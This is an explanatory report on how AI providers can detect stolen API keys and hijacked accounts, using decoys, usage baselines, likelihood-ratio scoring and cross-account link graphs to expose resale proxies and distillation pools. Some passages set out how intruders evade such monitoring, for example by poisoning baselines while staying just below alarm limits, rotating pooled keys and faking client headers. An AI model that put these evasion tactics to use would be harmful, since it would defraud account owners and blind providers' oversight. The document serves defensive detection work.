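Workload identity federation replaces fixed keys with temporary tokens, which limits how long a stolen credential works but not where it works. Anthropic made this generally available in June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*), and OpenAI has its own version. If a thief copies one of Anthropic's tokens, it works from anywhere until it expires, normally within an hour, and the theft itself raises no alarm. The provider may later see attempts to use the expired token, but legitimate programs with a renewal bug also make such attempts.

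A token that expires after an hour is much safer than a credential that never expires, especially against thieves who sell credentials days after stealing them. But the resale proxy Jet Night could have made over 60,000 calls in an hour. Combining the temporary token with an allowlist helps, because a stolen copy then works only before it expires and only from an allowed location.

Customers can also leave a fixed key behind by accident. Anthropic lets fixed keys work alongside federation so that customers can move one program at a time. If an old key is still in a program's settings, Anthropic's software uses it and silently ignores the federation setup, so the customer may wrongly think the program has stopped using fixed keys. Anthropic also warns that a permanent cloud credential can undermine federation if its holder can use it to obtain new identity tokens.

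Anyone can take apart a phone or desktop app and extract a key stored in it. Anthropic's App Attest option removes the key from the app. Once Apple's service confirms that the app is a genuine, unmodified copy, Anthropic issues it a token that lasts an hour and can only be used to send messages to a model. The option covers only Apple devices, though, and about 65% of the files in which Fishbein found keys were Android apps.

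### Decoy keys

A decoy key is a credential that no program needs, planted where only a thief would find it. A customer could create a key in an otherwise empty project, set a very low spending limit and leave the key in a settings file on a developer's laptop. The provider or customer then watches for any request that uses it. Because a decoy has no legitimate requests, an alarm doesn't have to separate the thief's requests from the owner's, as it would with an ordinary key.

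A single use of the key is therefore almost certain proof that someone has been in the place where it was. The main exception is a security scanner. Scanners like the one Demir and colleagues used test each key they find with a harmless request, so the customer has to check that the request didn't come from its own scanner. This matters more for a decoy in public code, which researchers will find as well as criminals. A decoy Claude key on GitHub also wouldn't last long, because it would be disabled under GitHub's agreement with Anthropic unless Anthropic made an exception.

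Decoys should work well against people who harvest keys in bulk, such as the hacktivist whose scanner tested every key it found. But an intruder who takes one working key from a production server may never touch the decoy on the laptop. So an unused decoy is no evidence that the customer's other keys are safe, and a provider can't use decoys to estimate how many accounts intruders have hijacked.

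Entro's exposed credentials worked much like decoys. For each attempt to use them, Entro recorded the time, the source address, the client software and the exact actions the intruder tried. A provider could learn the same things from a decoy of its own.

### When the intruder uses the owner's own machine

Every kind of binding checks whether a credential is used in the right place, so an intruder who controls the owner's machine can pass the check. Malware can send requests from the approved address and use the machine's certificate without copying it. A security chip doesn't reveal its private key, but it will generally sign whatever the owner's software sends it, and malware can pose as that software. When a temporary token expires, the malware can request another.

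GitGuardian studied 6,943 machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2, a self-spreading attack through poisoned npm packages in November 2025, and found that 59% were build runners, which automatically test and package code. Build runners are among the first places where companies would use temporary tokens for workload identities. Shai-Hulud 2 copied secrets and sent them elsewhere, so binding credentials to the runners would have made many of those copies useless. But malware that can read a runner's secrets can often send requests from the runner too, which binding would not stop.

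An intruder may not need malware if an AI agent is available. If METR had tied its key to the researcher's server, the copy that the intruders got from the agent there would have been useless, but they could have kept giving the agent tasks.

Gateways have the same weakness. A gateway is a server that holds a company's keys for several AI providers and forwards its employees' requests to them. Fishbein found gateways on the public internet that would list their available models to anyone, which showed that their keys still worked. Some of them may also accept prompts from strangers. A stranger's request would then reach the provider from the owner's server with the owner's key and certificate, and the only possible signs of misuse would be the number of requests or their content.

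## Learning each customer's normal use and scoring departures from it

If a stolen key never appears in a leak and the customer hasn't restricted it to a network or machine, the provider has to judge from the traffic whether an intruder is using it. The provider can build a baseline, which is a statistical description of the account's normal use, and measure how far current traffic differs from it. A risk score estimates how likely it is that an intruder is behind the current activity.

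Banks and websites have scored logins and payments this way for years, and most of the published error rates come from them. An AI provider can use the same mathematics almost unchanged, but the input signals are harder to reuse because some of the best ones depend on a person sitting at a device.

### Bank signals and their AI counterparts

Bank fraud systems monitor logins as well as payments. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (Walusimbi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes one design. For each session, the system uses the starting hour, the number of devices and cities, and events such as failed logins, password resets and new payees. For each payment, it uses the amount, how unusual that amount is for the account, the number of payments in the last ten minutes and the number of different recipients in the last day.

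Behavioural biometrics also measure how a person types or moves a pointer. In *Behavioral Authentication for Security and Safety* (2023), Wang, Tang and colleagues describe software that collects behaviour in the background, builds a profile of each user and accepts new activity only if it is similar enough to the profile. They argue that an intruder is unlikely to imitate another person's habits convincingly. That's plausible for a person at a keyboard, but when a program sends the API requests, there is no typing rhythm for an intruder to imitate.

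The table pairs each bank signal with the closest equivalent an AI provider can record. "Tools" in the table are functions, such as web search or a command line, that a request can make available to the model.

| Bank signal | Nearest AI signal | When a program is calling |
|---|---|---|
| Device, browser and operating system | The same, for people using a website or app | Only the name and version that the client software sends |
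| Network and location | IP address, network operator, approximate country | Still there, but it locates a server |
| Typing and pointer movement | The same, if the website or app records it | Gone |
| Pace of actions | Requests per minute and the gaps between them | Still there, though very fast use is normal |
| Hour of the day | Hour of the day | Still there, but weak for programs that run all night |
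| Failed logins, password resets, new devices | The same, for people who log in | Mostly gone, since a key needs no login |
| New payee | No real equivalent; perhaps a model the account hasn't called before, new tools or a newly created key | Still there |
| Amount | Tokens and dollars | Still there |

The lack of a payee makes stolen AI use much harder to detect. A thief who empties a bank account has to send the money somewhere, often to an account the owner has never paid. With a hijacked AI account, the thief receives the output in the reply to each request, so the only destination is the address the request came from.

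Stotsky (2025), in *Development of New Methods for Detection & Control of Credit Card Fraud Attacks*, notes that card fraud often begins with a run of small purchases before the large ones, which makes its start hard to detect from amounts alone. Similarly, thieves use one-token requests to test AI keys.

Device fingerprinting combines many details of a browser and computer, such as the browser's extensions and whether it is running in a virtual machine, into a description that few other devices share. It helps when people log in to a chat application. When a program accesses the service instead, a thief can easily copy the name and version of the customer's client software, or may match them by accident, since many customers use the provider's official Python library.

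Many programs are extremely regular, so departures from their normal use are easier to spot than a person's. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses signals such as a new device or an hour the person almost never works for people, and a new caller, a new destination or an abnormal volume of calls for services. The accounting firm's invoice program might send requests to one model from one server, never offer it any tools and never request more than 1,024 tokens. If a request made with the program's key suddenly offered a command line to a different model, that would be much stranger than a person trying a new feature. Coding agents are less regular, so how much this helps depends on what the key is for.

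### The ratio behind risk-based authentication

Risk-based authentication means asking for extra proof of identity only when a login looks unusual. The site checks the password, compares the login's circumstances with the user's history, and calculates a risk score. It lets the user in if the score is low, and otherwise requires a step-up check, such as a code sent by email, or blocks the login.

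*Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-documented way to calculate the score and reports a test of it at LinkedIn. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites observations suggesting that Google and Amazon have used it too.

The method compares two probabilities. One is how likely the evidence would be if an intruder were logging in, and the other is how likely it would be if the owner were. Dividing the intruder's probability by the owner's gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem then combines the ratio with how common intruders are:

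```
odds of an intruder, given the evidence
    = odds of an intruder beforehand
      × P(evidence | intruder) / P(evidence | owner)
```

If a provider knew both probabilities exactly, no other test could catch more intruders at the same false-positive rate. In practice, it has to estimate them from very little data. A particular owner may never have used this browser on this network before, even if the login is honest. Freeman and colleagues therefore treat the features as independent, estimate each one separately and multiply the results. For a user u and features x1, x2 and so on, their score is:

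```
score = [P(A | x1) · P(x1) / P(x1 | u, L)]
      × [P(A | x2) · P(x2) / P(x2 | u, L)] × ...
      × P(u | A) / P(u | L)
```

Here A stands for an attack and L for a legitimate login. P(x1 | u, L) is the share of the user's own past logins with that feature, such as a particular network. P(x1) is the share of all users' logins with that feature. P(A | x1) comes from a reputation system, which estimates how likely activity from that network is to be abusive. The last fraction adjusts for how attractive the user is as a target and how often they log in. The formula doesn't need examples of confirmed takeovers, which helps a provider that has few.

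Simple counting fails when a login comes from a network the owner has never used, because the score then has a zero in the denominator. Smoothing fixes this by reserving some probability for things that haven't happened yet. If the owner has logged in from nine addresses and the site allows for three unseen ones, an unseen address gets a probability of 1 in 12 instead of zero. That probability is higher if the address belongs to the owner's usual internet provider and lower if it's in a new country.

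The amount of smoothing greatly affected detection. The initial settings made a login from a new country only about half as probable as one from a familiar address, which seemed far too lenient. With one of the smoothing methods, changing the allowance for unseen addresses raised recall from 43% to 88% at the same false-positive rate. An AI provider could easily build the right formula and still get poor results because of badly chosen smoothing.

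### How well it works on logins

Freeman and colleagues used six months of LinkedIn logins as history and tested the method on the next six. They had about 300,000 legitimate logins and two sets of real attacks. One set came from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that tried stolen passwords. The other involved accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised.

A simple rule that flagged every login from a new country caught 99% of the botnet's attempts, but only about 7% of the compromised accounts. At a 10% false-positive rate, the full method caught 95% of the botnet's attempts and 77% of the compromised accounts. Those accounts were a hard test because the attackers had already got past LinkedIn's existing defences.

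Much of that performance came from the reputation scores. Without them, recall on the compromised accounts fell from 77% to 60%. The researchers also simulated an attacker who copied the victim's browser description and used an address in the same country. Against that attacker, removing the scores lowered recall from 74% to 19%. A network's reputation is based on how its traffic has affected other customers, so a provider can't get it from one account's baseline.

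Wiefling and colleagues tested the method on a much larger set of logins, from a service run by the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, 12.5 million of them successful. They set the detection threshold to catch a chosen share of attackers, then replayed the legitimate logins to see how often account owners would have faced an extra check.

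To catch 99% of simulated attackers who used the victim's country and a likely device and browser, the method had to challenge a typical owner at every fourth login, once the owner had 12 logins on record. Catching 98% required a challenge at every sixth login, and catching 90% required one at every twelfth. Telenor's security team had also found 87 real takeovers, and the method caught 78% of them while challenging a typical owner at about every sixth login. That's close to LinkedIn's 77%, though both figures leave out takeovers that nobody at either company noticed.

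These results are respectable for a website that can respond to an alarm by emailing a code, but they would be poor for a provider that had to investigate every alarm. With LinkedIn's recall of 77% and false-positive rate of 10%, if 0.1% of accounts were hijacked, the provider would flag about 130 innocent accounts for each hijacked one it caught.

More attack data doesn't necessarily help. When Wiefling and colleagues added data from failed logins about which browsers and networks attackers used, the system challenged account owners more often. Attackers had probably chosen popular browsers, so honest users of those browsers got higher risk scores. An AI provider would make the same mistake on a large scale if it treated the official Python library as suspicious because thieves use it.

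### An invented example with a stolen key

Suppose a provider scores every key once a day, and an intruder is using the key in 1 of every 10,000 cases. Today someone is using the accounting firm's key from a new network, with new client software, at an unusual hour. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Evidence | If an intruder is using the key | If only the owner is | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
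| New network | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 |
| New client software | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 |
| Odd hour | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| All three | | | 1,350 |

Before this evidence, the odds of an intruder are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 1,350 gives odds of 1,350 to 9,999, a probability of about 12%. The new network alone would have raised the probability to only 0.2%, and the network and client together to about 5%. So there is probably no intruder, even though the evidence is 1,350 times as likely with one as without.

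Weak signals can add up in the same way. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a case where each measurement is only slightly unusual for the account but the combination stands out. If five signals are independent and each favours an intruder by 3 to 1, together they favour one by 243 to 1.

Departures from normal use often aren't independent. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.02 for the accounting firm assumes that owners change network and client software together only 0.1% of the time. But when a developer moves a program from a laptop to a cloud server, both usually change at once. If owners make the two changes together 1.5% of the time, the ratio for the pair is 0.54 divided by 0.015, or 36, instead of 540. Including the odd hour brings the total to 90, and the probability of an intruder falls from 12% to about 0.9%.

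Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this flaw, because mobile browsers tend to appear on phone networks. They found that the browser and network still gave complementary information, and that using confirmed cases to adjust each feature's weight improved the results. I am less optimistic about API traffic, where one deployment can change nearly everything the provider sees.

Counting the same signal every day causes the same problem. A new network that appears on Monday will probably still be there on Tuesday, whether the customer or a thief is using it. If the provider multiplied the odds by 18 again each day, it would be more than 99% sure of a theft by Friday without learning anything new.

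The extra days are better used to check whether the old traffic has stopped. A firm that moves its program to a new server usually switches off the old one, but a thief who copies a key leaves the firm's program running, so the old and new traffic continue side by side. This check separates theft from an ordinary move better than the new network does, though it isn't proof either, because some companies run the same program in several places.

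### Models that read the whole history

The ratio method treats a login as a few separate facts and mostly ignores their order. Banks' systems have had a similar limitation. *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi and Byron, 2025) reports that banks typically score each session on its own, using large collections of decision trees.

Several financial companies now train neural networks on long sequences of customer events, much as AI companies train language models on text. *EventGPT* (2026) lists models from Nubank, Revolut and Visa, and one that Starling Bank plans to deploy in 2027. The order and timing of events seem to contain useful information. *FraudTransformer* (2025), a model that accounts for the time between events, beat three standard methods that used hand-made features when tested on payment data from HSBC.

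Sequences of device or card numbers are hard to learn from because a number means nothing by itself and new ones appear all the time. *ID2Pattern* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by recording how an identifier recurs instead of what it is. Suppose a customer's last five events came from devices A, A, A, B and B. The fourth event is described as "second device to appear, new, seen once", and the fifth as "second device to appear, not new, seen twice, last seen one event ago". The descriptions would be the same for any other pair of devices, so a pattern learned from one customer applies to the next.

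This should suit an AI provider, since it could describe networks and client programs in the same way. On three public datasets, the model caught 10%, 22% and 50% of the bad cases while wrongly flagging at most 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It beat all 14 competing methods on each dataset. In the dataset where it caught 22%, only 0.12% of transactions were fraudulent, so about 19 of every 20 flagged transactions would be legitimate. The datasets cover card fraud, money laundering and illicit cryptocurrency payments, not account takeover in particular.

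One pattern in the card data began with a city that was rare in the cardholder's long history but made up 30% of the last 30 transactions and 57% of the last seven. When a payment to an unfamiliar merchant followed, fraud was 222 times as common as usual. A stolen AI key might show a similar pattern, with a network that is almost absent from the key's past six months of use but accounts for most of its use in the past hour.

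Banks often publish only relative improvements, which are hard to interpret. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Revolut model trained on 24 billion events that raised fraud recall by 65% over the company's earlier model. That could mean a rise from 10% to 16.5% or from 50% to 82.5%. *Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 25% relative gain in recall on more than 130 million bank sessions. This study concerns account takeover, but its model also uses links between accounts, so the gain doesn't all come from better baselines of each customer's normal use.

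More complex models don't always perform better. Walusimbi and Ssentongo compared simple rules, a neural network that reads sequences, and a system combining several methods. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. On account takeover sessions, the rules scored 1.0, the neural network 0.47 and the combined system 0.74. On session hijacking, the rules scored 0 and the combined system 0.58.

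The data were simulated, and the perfect score probably means that the simulated takeovers contained exactly the signs the rules looked for, such as repeated failed logins. Both authors also run a company that intends to sell the system. Still, the zero on session hijacking is probably the more relevant result for an AI provider, because a thief with a working API key or session token never fails a login.

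The published test closest to continuous monitoring of AI use may be a study of web browsing, *Profiling Users by Modeling Web Transactions* (Tomšů, Marchal and Asokan, 2017). The study trained a separate model on each of 25 users' web traffic, using features such as website category and file type. It then tested whether each model accepted its own user's traffic and rejected everyone else's, one minute at a time.

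The study reports a 90% true-positive rate and a 7.3% false-positive rate, but it counts recognizing the owner as the positive result. The models therefore flagged about 93% of other people's minutes and wrongly flagged about 10% of the owner's. Over an eight-hour day, that would be nearly 50 false alarms per person. Combining several minutes before raising an alarm would help but would slow the response.

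Average results also don't show when two users look alike. One user's model accepted all of another user's traffic. Software generated the traffic for all 25 users, and real people may be less consistent. An AI provider that serves many small companies running similar support chatbots will probably have plenty of accounts that a baseline can't tell apart.

### Key, user or organization

A provider can keep a baseline for each key, each user or the whole organization. Suppose an organization makes a million requests a day with 200 keys, and one key goes from 500 requests a day to 5,000. That key's traffic has grown tenfold, but the organization's total has risen by less than half a percent. The provider would see the change immediately if it kept a baseline for the key, but would miss it if it only kept one for the organization.

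However, keys don't always last long enough to build up a history. A customer who follows good practice may replace them every month, and access tokens from workload federation normally expire within an hour. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes how a long-lived user on a cloud platform takes on a role, gets a temporary credential from it, and makes calls with that credential. In these cases, the provider should attach the history to the service account or role that stays the same, so that a replacement credential doesn't look like a new customer.

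Per-user baselines work well for chat subscriptions, where one person has a few devices and fairly steady habits. They are less useful when a team shares a login or when a company sells an application to thousands of clients and routes all their requests through one API key. In the second case, the account's usage combines that of many people, and it changes whenever a large client joins or leaves.

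The organization's baseline is still necessary because some events don't belong to any existing key. An intruder with an administrator's login can create a new key, which has no history to compare against. The provider can instead check the organization's history. If the organization has created two keys in three years and then creates six in one night, the provider can notice this before anyone uses them.

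So it makes sense to keep all three and fall back from one to the next, as the LinkedIn method does with addresses, internet providers and countries. A new key can start with the normal use of its service account, then that of the organization, and finally that of similar customers. The risk is that an intruder's new key also inherits the organization's good history.

### New customers, launches and bursts

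A new customer has no history to compare against, which is known as the cold-start problem. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), a study of a small website, concluded that a single past login was enough to catch over 99% of targeted attackers while challenging the owner on no more than half of logins. At Telenor, Wiefling and colleagues needed eight past logins for similar results. Eight logins can take a long time to accumulate, since half of Telenor's users logged in no more than twice during the year.

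Infrequent users are hard to distinguish from attackers even after they have a history. When the alarm was set to catch 99% of targeted attackers, it challenged people who logged in daily at about one login in four. It challenged those who logged in weekly or less at almost every login, because browsers and IP addresses change between visits. A firm that uses an AI model only to prepare quarterly accounts would have the same problem.

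If an API customer sends 10,000 requests on its first day, all from one server, the provider learns very little about which other networks the customer uses. The requests reflect a single choice of server, so the provider shouldn't treat the appearance of a second server as a 1-in-10,000 event.

When the provider launches a model, many customers try it at once, which disturbs their baselines. Suppose that on a normal day 60% of intruders request a model unfamiliar to the account, and only 1% of owners do. An intruder is then 60 times as likely as an owner to make such a request. If the owners' share rises to 30% in launch week, an intruder is only twice as likely to make one. These numbers are invented, but the provider can measure the real share of owners from its own traffic and adjust the score as the launch proceeds.

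A customer's product launch changes the activity of only one account. Requests may jump twentyfold and continue through the night as users arrive from other time zones. They will often still come from the customer's usual servers and client software, whereas requests made with a copied key usually come from a new network. The provider can't rely on this difference if the customer rents extra servers for the launch. Innocent mistakes can also look unusual. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* gives the example of an automated service that begins failing to log in at regular intervals after somebody changes a setting.

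Agents make volume harder to interpret even without a launch. A developer may ask a few questions one day and leave several coding agents running overnight the next. A common way to set an alarm threshold is to add three standard deviations, a measure of how much the values typically vary, to the average. If a customer spends $10 on 29 days of a month and $500 on the other, the average is $26 and the standard deviation is $88. Because of that one day of heavy legitimate use, the alarm wouldn't go off below about $290, and an intruder could spend more than $250 a day unnoticed.

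The provider can do better by describing ordinary days and bursts separately. It could then check how often bursts occur, how long they last and whether they come from the same client software as before. An intruder who spends $250 every day for a week would stand out, even though the owner has spent more in a single day.

### When the intruder becomes part of the baseline

Customers' habits change, so the baseline has to be updated. Stotsky recommends a moving window with exponential forgetting, which drops old transactions and gives the most weight to recent ones. This reduces false alarms when a cardholder's habits change, but it also counts recent behaviour as normal, including an intruder's.

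Suppose an account's owner spends $100 a day. Each night the provider moves the baseline 10% of the way towards that day's spending, and it flags any day that exceeds the baseline by more than 50%. An intruder who keeps total spending 40% above the baseline is never flagged, and the baseline rises by 4% a day. After 30 days it has reached about $324, and the intruder can spend about $354 a day on top of the owner's $100. After 60 days the baseline is over $1,000.

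Researchers call this poisoning. Freeman and colleagues left it to future work because they thought an attacker would find it very hard to manipulate the login history. That was reasonable for a website that challenges an intruder at login. But once an intruder has a working AI key, every request the provider accepts as normal can enter the customer's usage history.

Walusimbi and Ssentongo's bank design updates the baseline after events with a low risk score. This keeps obvious fraud out of the history, but not the activity of an intruder who stays just below the limit. An intruder can also make a harmful action look normal without planning to. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector that failed to flag the manual deletion of a cloud storage folder because the same account had recently done several other things with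 that folder. The proposed remedy is a lower alarm threshold for actions known to be risky. For an AI account, those might include creating keys or removing a spending limit.

Keeping an older baseline alongside the recent one is a simple defence. In the invented case, the intruder's total reaches $151 on the third day, which a fixed baseline of $100 with the same 50% limit would flag, although the moving baseline never does. However, a growing company will also exceed its old baseline, and the provider will have to confirm that the growth is real before resetting the baseline.

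A baseline is useful only if it predates the intruder. If a developer accidentally publishes a key on the day it is created, the key's history may include a thief's requests from the start. Asking the owner is then the only reliable way to learn which requests are legitimate.

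## Linking activity across accounts to find a shared operator

Suppose an intruder has stolen a key from each of 200 organizations and spends $5 a day on each key. Most companies wouldn't notice so small an amount, and checking each key against its own baseline may never raise an alarm. But if the intruder sends all the requests from one rented machine, the provider can discover, only by comparing accounts, that the same machine is using keys from 200 unrelated organizations.

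Intruders leave links between accounts because using separate equipment for every victim takes money and effort. Kurshan and Shen (2021) make a similar point about banks in *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection*, writing that criminals repeat attacks to be efficient and that banks can look for the repetition. Fixed rules, such as flagging any transaction over $10,000, had stopped working because criminals soon learned the limits and got around them.

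### Capital One's graph of sessions

Nayebi Kerdabadi and Byron describe ATLAS, a Capital One system for detecting account takeover. It uses a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is an online session in which a customer attempts something risky, such as transferring money. An edge runs from an earlier session to a later one if the two share an account, a device or an IP address.

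Edges run only forward in time, so a session's score depends only on what came before it. ATLAS also ignores edges older than a set age and keeps only the most recent few for each kind of identifier. Otherwise a session from a busy office could have thousands of neighbours, and the bank has only about a quarter of a second to score it. Accuracy improved steadily as the researchers raised the cap from one past session to ten and the age limit from one day to 120.

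ATLAS also uses the outcomes of past sessions, but only those the bank already knew when the new session began. Suppose a new session is linked to five earlier ones, and investigators have ruled on three of them and found that two were fraudulent. ATLAS then records three known outcomes, two frauds, a fraud rate of 67%, and a "yes" for whether any linked session is known to be fraudulent. The other two sessions don't count yet, even if they later turn out to be fraudulent. Without this restriction, the test would have given the model information that no bank has at the time.

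For each session, a neural network called GraphSAGE then averages the descriptions of the linked sessions and combines the result with the session's own description. It repeats this two or three times, so the result can include evidence from sessions several links away. Fraud on one account can therefore raise the score of another account that has used the same device.

The graph had more than 100 million sessions and about a billion links. The researchers trained the models on eight months of data, tuned them on the next two, and tested them on the following five. They compared ATLAS with the bank's existing system, which scores each session alone.

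| Model | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Existing system | 79.83 |
| Links between sessions | 82.27 |
| Links and past fraud labels | 84.46 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen fraudulent session a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Guessing would get 50% and a perfect model 100%. The existing system ranked about 20 of every 100 such pairs wrongly, and ATLAS about 16.

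Links contributed 2.44 points of the improvement and past labels contributed 2.19. More elaborate neural networks added little, which is encouraging for a provider with good records but no large research team. The 6.38% gain in the paper's abstract is a relative figure for one of two customer segments. The overall relative gain was 5.8%.

ATLAS also cut customer friction (extra checks on customers) by more than half. That may matter more to a bank than the AUC, but the paper doesn't give the number of checks or the share of fraud caught at that setting. Capital One withheld the base rate, so outsiders can't calculate the precision. With the same AUC, recall and false-positive rate, precision would be up to about 100 times lower if 1 session in 100,000 were fraudulent than if 1 in 1,000 were.

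An AI provider would probably benefit less from past labels than Capital One did. Bank customers notice missing money and complain, which gives the bank a steady supply of confirmed cases. But intruders used METR's key for three weeks, and a victim whose bill rises by $5 a day may never complain.

### Inside a resale proxy

Resale proxies should be the easiest operations to find by linking accounts, because they depend on pooling many people's credentials. The operator sells customers its own keys or credits. For each request, the proxy checks the customer's balance, picks a credential from the pool, converts the request to the AI provider's format and forwards it, then returns the answer and charges the customer. Anthropic reports that fraudulent resellers keep rotating in new stolen keys and session tokens and use each one until its allowance runs out.

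Requests from a student, a programmer and a marketing office using the proxy can all reach the AI provider under the key of a company that employs none of them, so they appear to come from a single account holder. If the proxy rotates among stolen keys, it can also split one customer's conversation across several victims. A program using a typical chat API resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the fifth message might arrive under a dental clinic's key with four earlier exchanges that the provider handled under a law firm's key. Unless the proxy keeps each customer on one key, the provider could look for long conversations that move between unrelated organizations.

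Many of these services run the same software. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to AI models without disclosing where they get it, 15 of them run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves. Eleven of the 17 ran on open-source programs for pooling and redistributing access, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. Unit 42 names the same two programs. A provider that learns to recognize their traffic could find many resellers at once. But a company can also use OneAPI to manage keys it bought legitimately, so the software alone isn't evidence of theft.

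The best-documented account pools consist of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models, an average of only about 670 exchanges per account. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

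Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts also had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were harder to recognize as one operation because it used several types of account and reached Claude by different routes.

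Shared payment methods won't help link hijacked accounts, because each victim pays with their own card. IP addresses, client software and timing still help, though timing can mislead. When Anthropic released a new model, the company MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but many honest customers also switch quickly.

A link between accounts may identify the proxy but not who sent the requests. Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to the organization behind them instead of banning them one by one.

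*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that rotating accounts doesn't fully evade defences that track each user, because new accounts take money and effort to set up and switching between them may create patterns that the provider can detect across its platform. The first reason is much weaker for stolen accounts, since the victims have already passed the sign-up checks, but the second still applies.

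### How account pools choose an account

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into an API for other programs. It traced 1,588 routes by which a request could reach an AI service and found account selection or rotation on 304 of them (19%). The study covers free tiers, trials and promotional credits. It excludes routes that rely only on paid subscriptions or developer APIs, so it doesn't measure how common rotation is among stolen paid accounts.

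The code does show what rotation looks like in practice. One project, Antigravity-Tools-LS, uses the first eligible account on its list that has any allowance left for the requested model. This drains the accounts one after another, so use of one account stops at about the time use of the next starts. Another project, deepseek-free-api, picks a credential at random for each request and keeps it for any retries. This spreads the load, so many accounts show similar use at the same time. A provider looking for only one of these patterns would miss the other.

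The projects also copy heavily from one another. Hou and colleagues found 1,828 code changes that appeared in more than one project, across 90 projects. Two pools that behave identically may therefore have different operators who downloaded the same code. Projects can also disguise their software, and on 287 routes they adapted the client identity or headers sent to the AI service.

### A small link graph

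The following invented graph shows credentials from six organizations, all used tonight from addresses where the provider had never seen them before.

```
accounting firm ---+
dental clinic -----+--- address A (a rented server)
game studio -------+

dental clinic -----+--- address B (another rented server)
law firm ----------+

university lab ----+--- address C (a cloud platform's
travel agency -----+    exit, shared by 4,000 customers)
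```

In the earlier accounting firm example, a new network, new client software and an odd hour left only a 0.9% chance of an intruder. Suppose that in 30% of thefts, the key turns up at a newly used rented server on the same day as the keys of at least two other, unrelated organizations, and that this happens in only 0.1% of honest moves. The link is then 300 times as likely with an intruder as without one. It raises the odds of an intruder from 90:9,999 to 27,000:9,999, a probability of about 73%.

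The law firm shares no address with the accounting firm, but the dental clinic's key connects them. If the game studio reports a theft, the provider has good reason to check the clinic and the accounting firm immediately, and weaker reason to check the law firm. Scores based on past labels work in much the same way, except that a model estimates the weight of each kind of link from old cases.

How often would such a group form by chance? Suppose 2,000 organizations start using a new address each day, and each is equally likely to land on any of a million addresses:

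```
pairs:   (2,000 × 1,999 / 2) / 1,000,000           = about 2 a day
triples: (2,000 × 1,999 × 1,998 / 6) / 1,000,000²  = about 0.0013 a day
```

Two unrelated accounts would share a new address by chance about twice a day, but three would do so only about once in two years. The group at address A is therefore very suspicious, though not proof of hijacking. An agency that builds chatbots for small businesses might run all three clients' programs on one server, each with the client's own key, so the example allows for honest groups in 0.1% of moves, far more than chance would produce. Checking whether the three clients' old traffic has stopped helps here too, because it probably would have if an agency had taken over their programs.

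### Links that mean nothing

Real organizations are spread unevenly over a million addresses, because some cloud services send many customers' traffic out through the same few. If 100 of the 2,000 organizations move to a service with 50 shared addresses, chance alone produces about 65 groups of three that share an address each day. The university lab and the travel agency are linked in this way, so their link is almost no evidence of a shared operator.

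Office networks cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Everyone in a shared office building may reach the internet through one IP address, so a dozen unrelated startups can look like one operator. A consultant who visits several clients can also make their networks appear linked by using the same laptop on each.

Popular software creates even larger false groups. When a coding agent releases an update, thousands of organizations may start sending the same new version number on the same day. Their requests also contain the same built-in instructions from the agent to the model, so matching text at the start of a request doesn't prove that accounts share a script.

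Unit 42's list of signs of recent token theft includes a client name beginning "Go-http-client/2.0", which programs written in the Go language send by default. This is a weak link because, on its own, it would connect the thieves to many innocent developers. The list also includes IP addresses, three of which differ only in their last number. Those three probably belong to the same hosting company and perhaps to the same customer, so a provider should check for neighbouring addresses as well as exact matches.

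One correction is to give a link less weight when many organizations share the address, device or software behind it, but this would hide the largest operations best. The accounting firm's link through address A would count for far more than the travel agency's through address C. However, links through a resale proxy with 4,000 stolen keys would get almost no weight, because the proxy would look like a popular cloud exit.

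The provider can avoid this by checking where each organization's traffic usually comes from and counting the organizations for which this address is a new, second location. Most customers of an ordinary cloud exit run their programs there and have done so for some time, so the count should be small for an established exit, except when a big customer group migrates. It should be large for a resale proxy, because the keys behind it belong to organizations whose normal traffic comes from somewhere else.

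### What companies can tell each other

A pool may hold keys for several AI providers, and each provider sees only its own part of the traffic. The intruder at Comet, for example, reached keys for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so when one provider noticed unusual activity, a warning would have helped the other.

Bourla (2026) simulated this kind of sharing for payments in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*. The system combines details such as a device's model, browser and screen resolution, then uses a secret key to turn them into a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same details and key. Institutions share the hash along with counts of fraudulent and legitimate transactions from that device. They don't exchange customer records, though that alone doesn't show how well hashing protects people's privacy.

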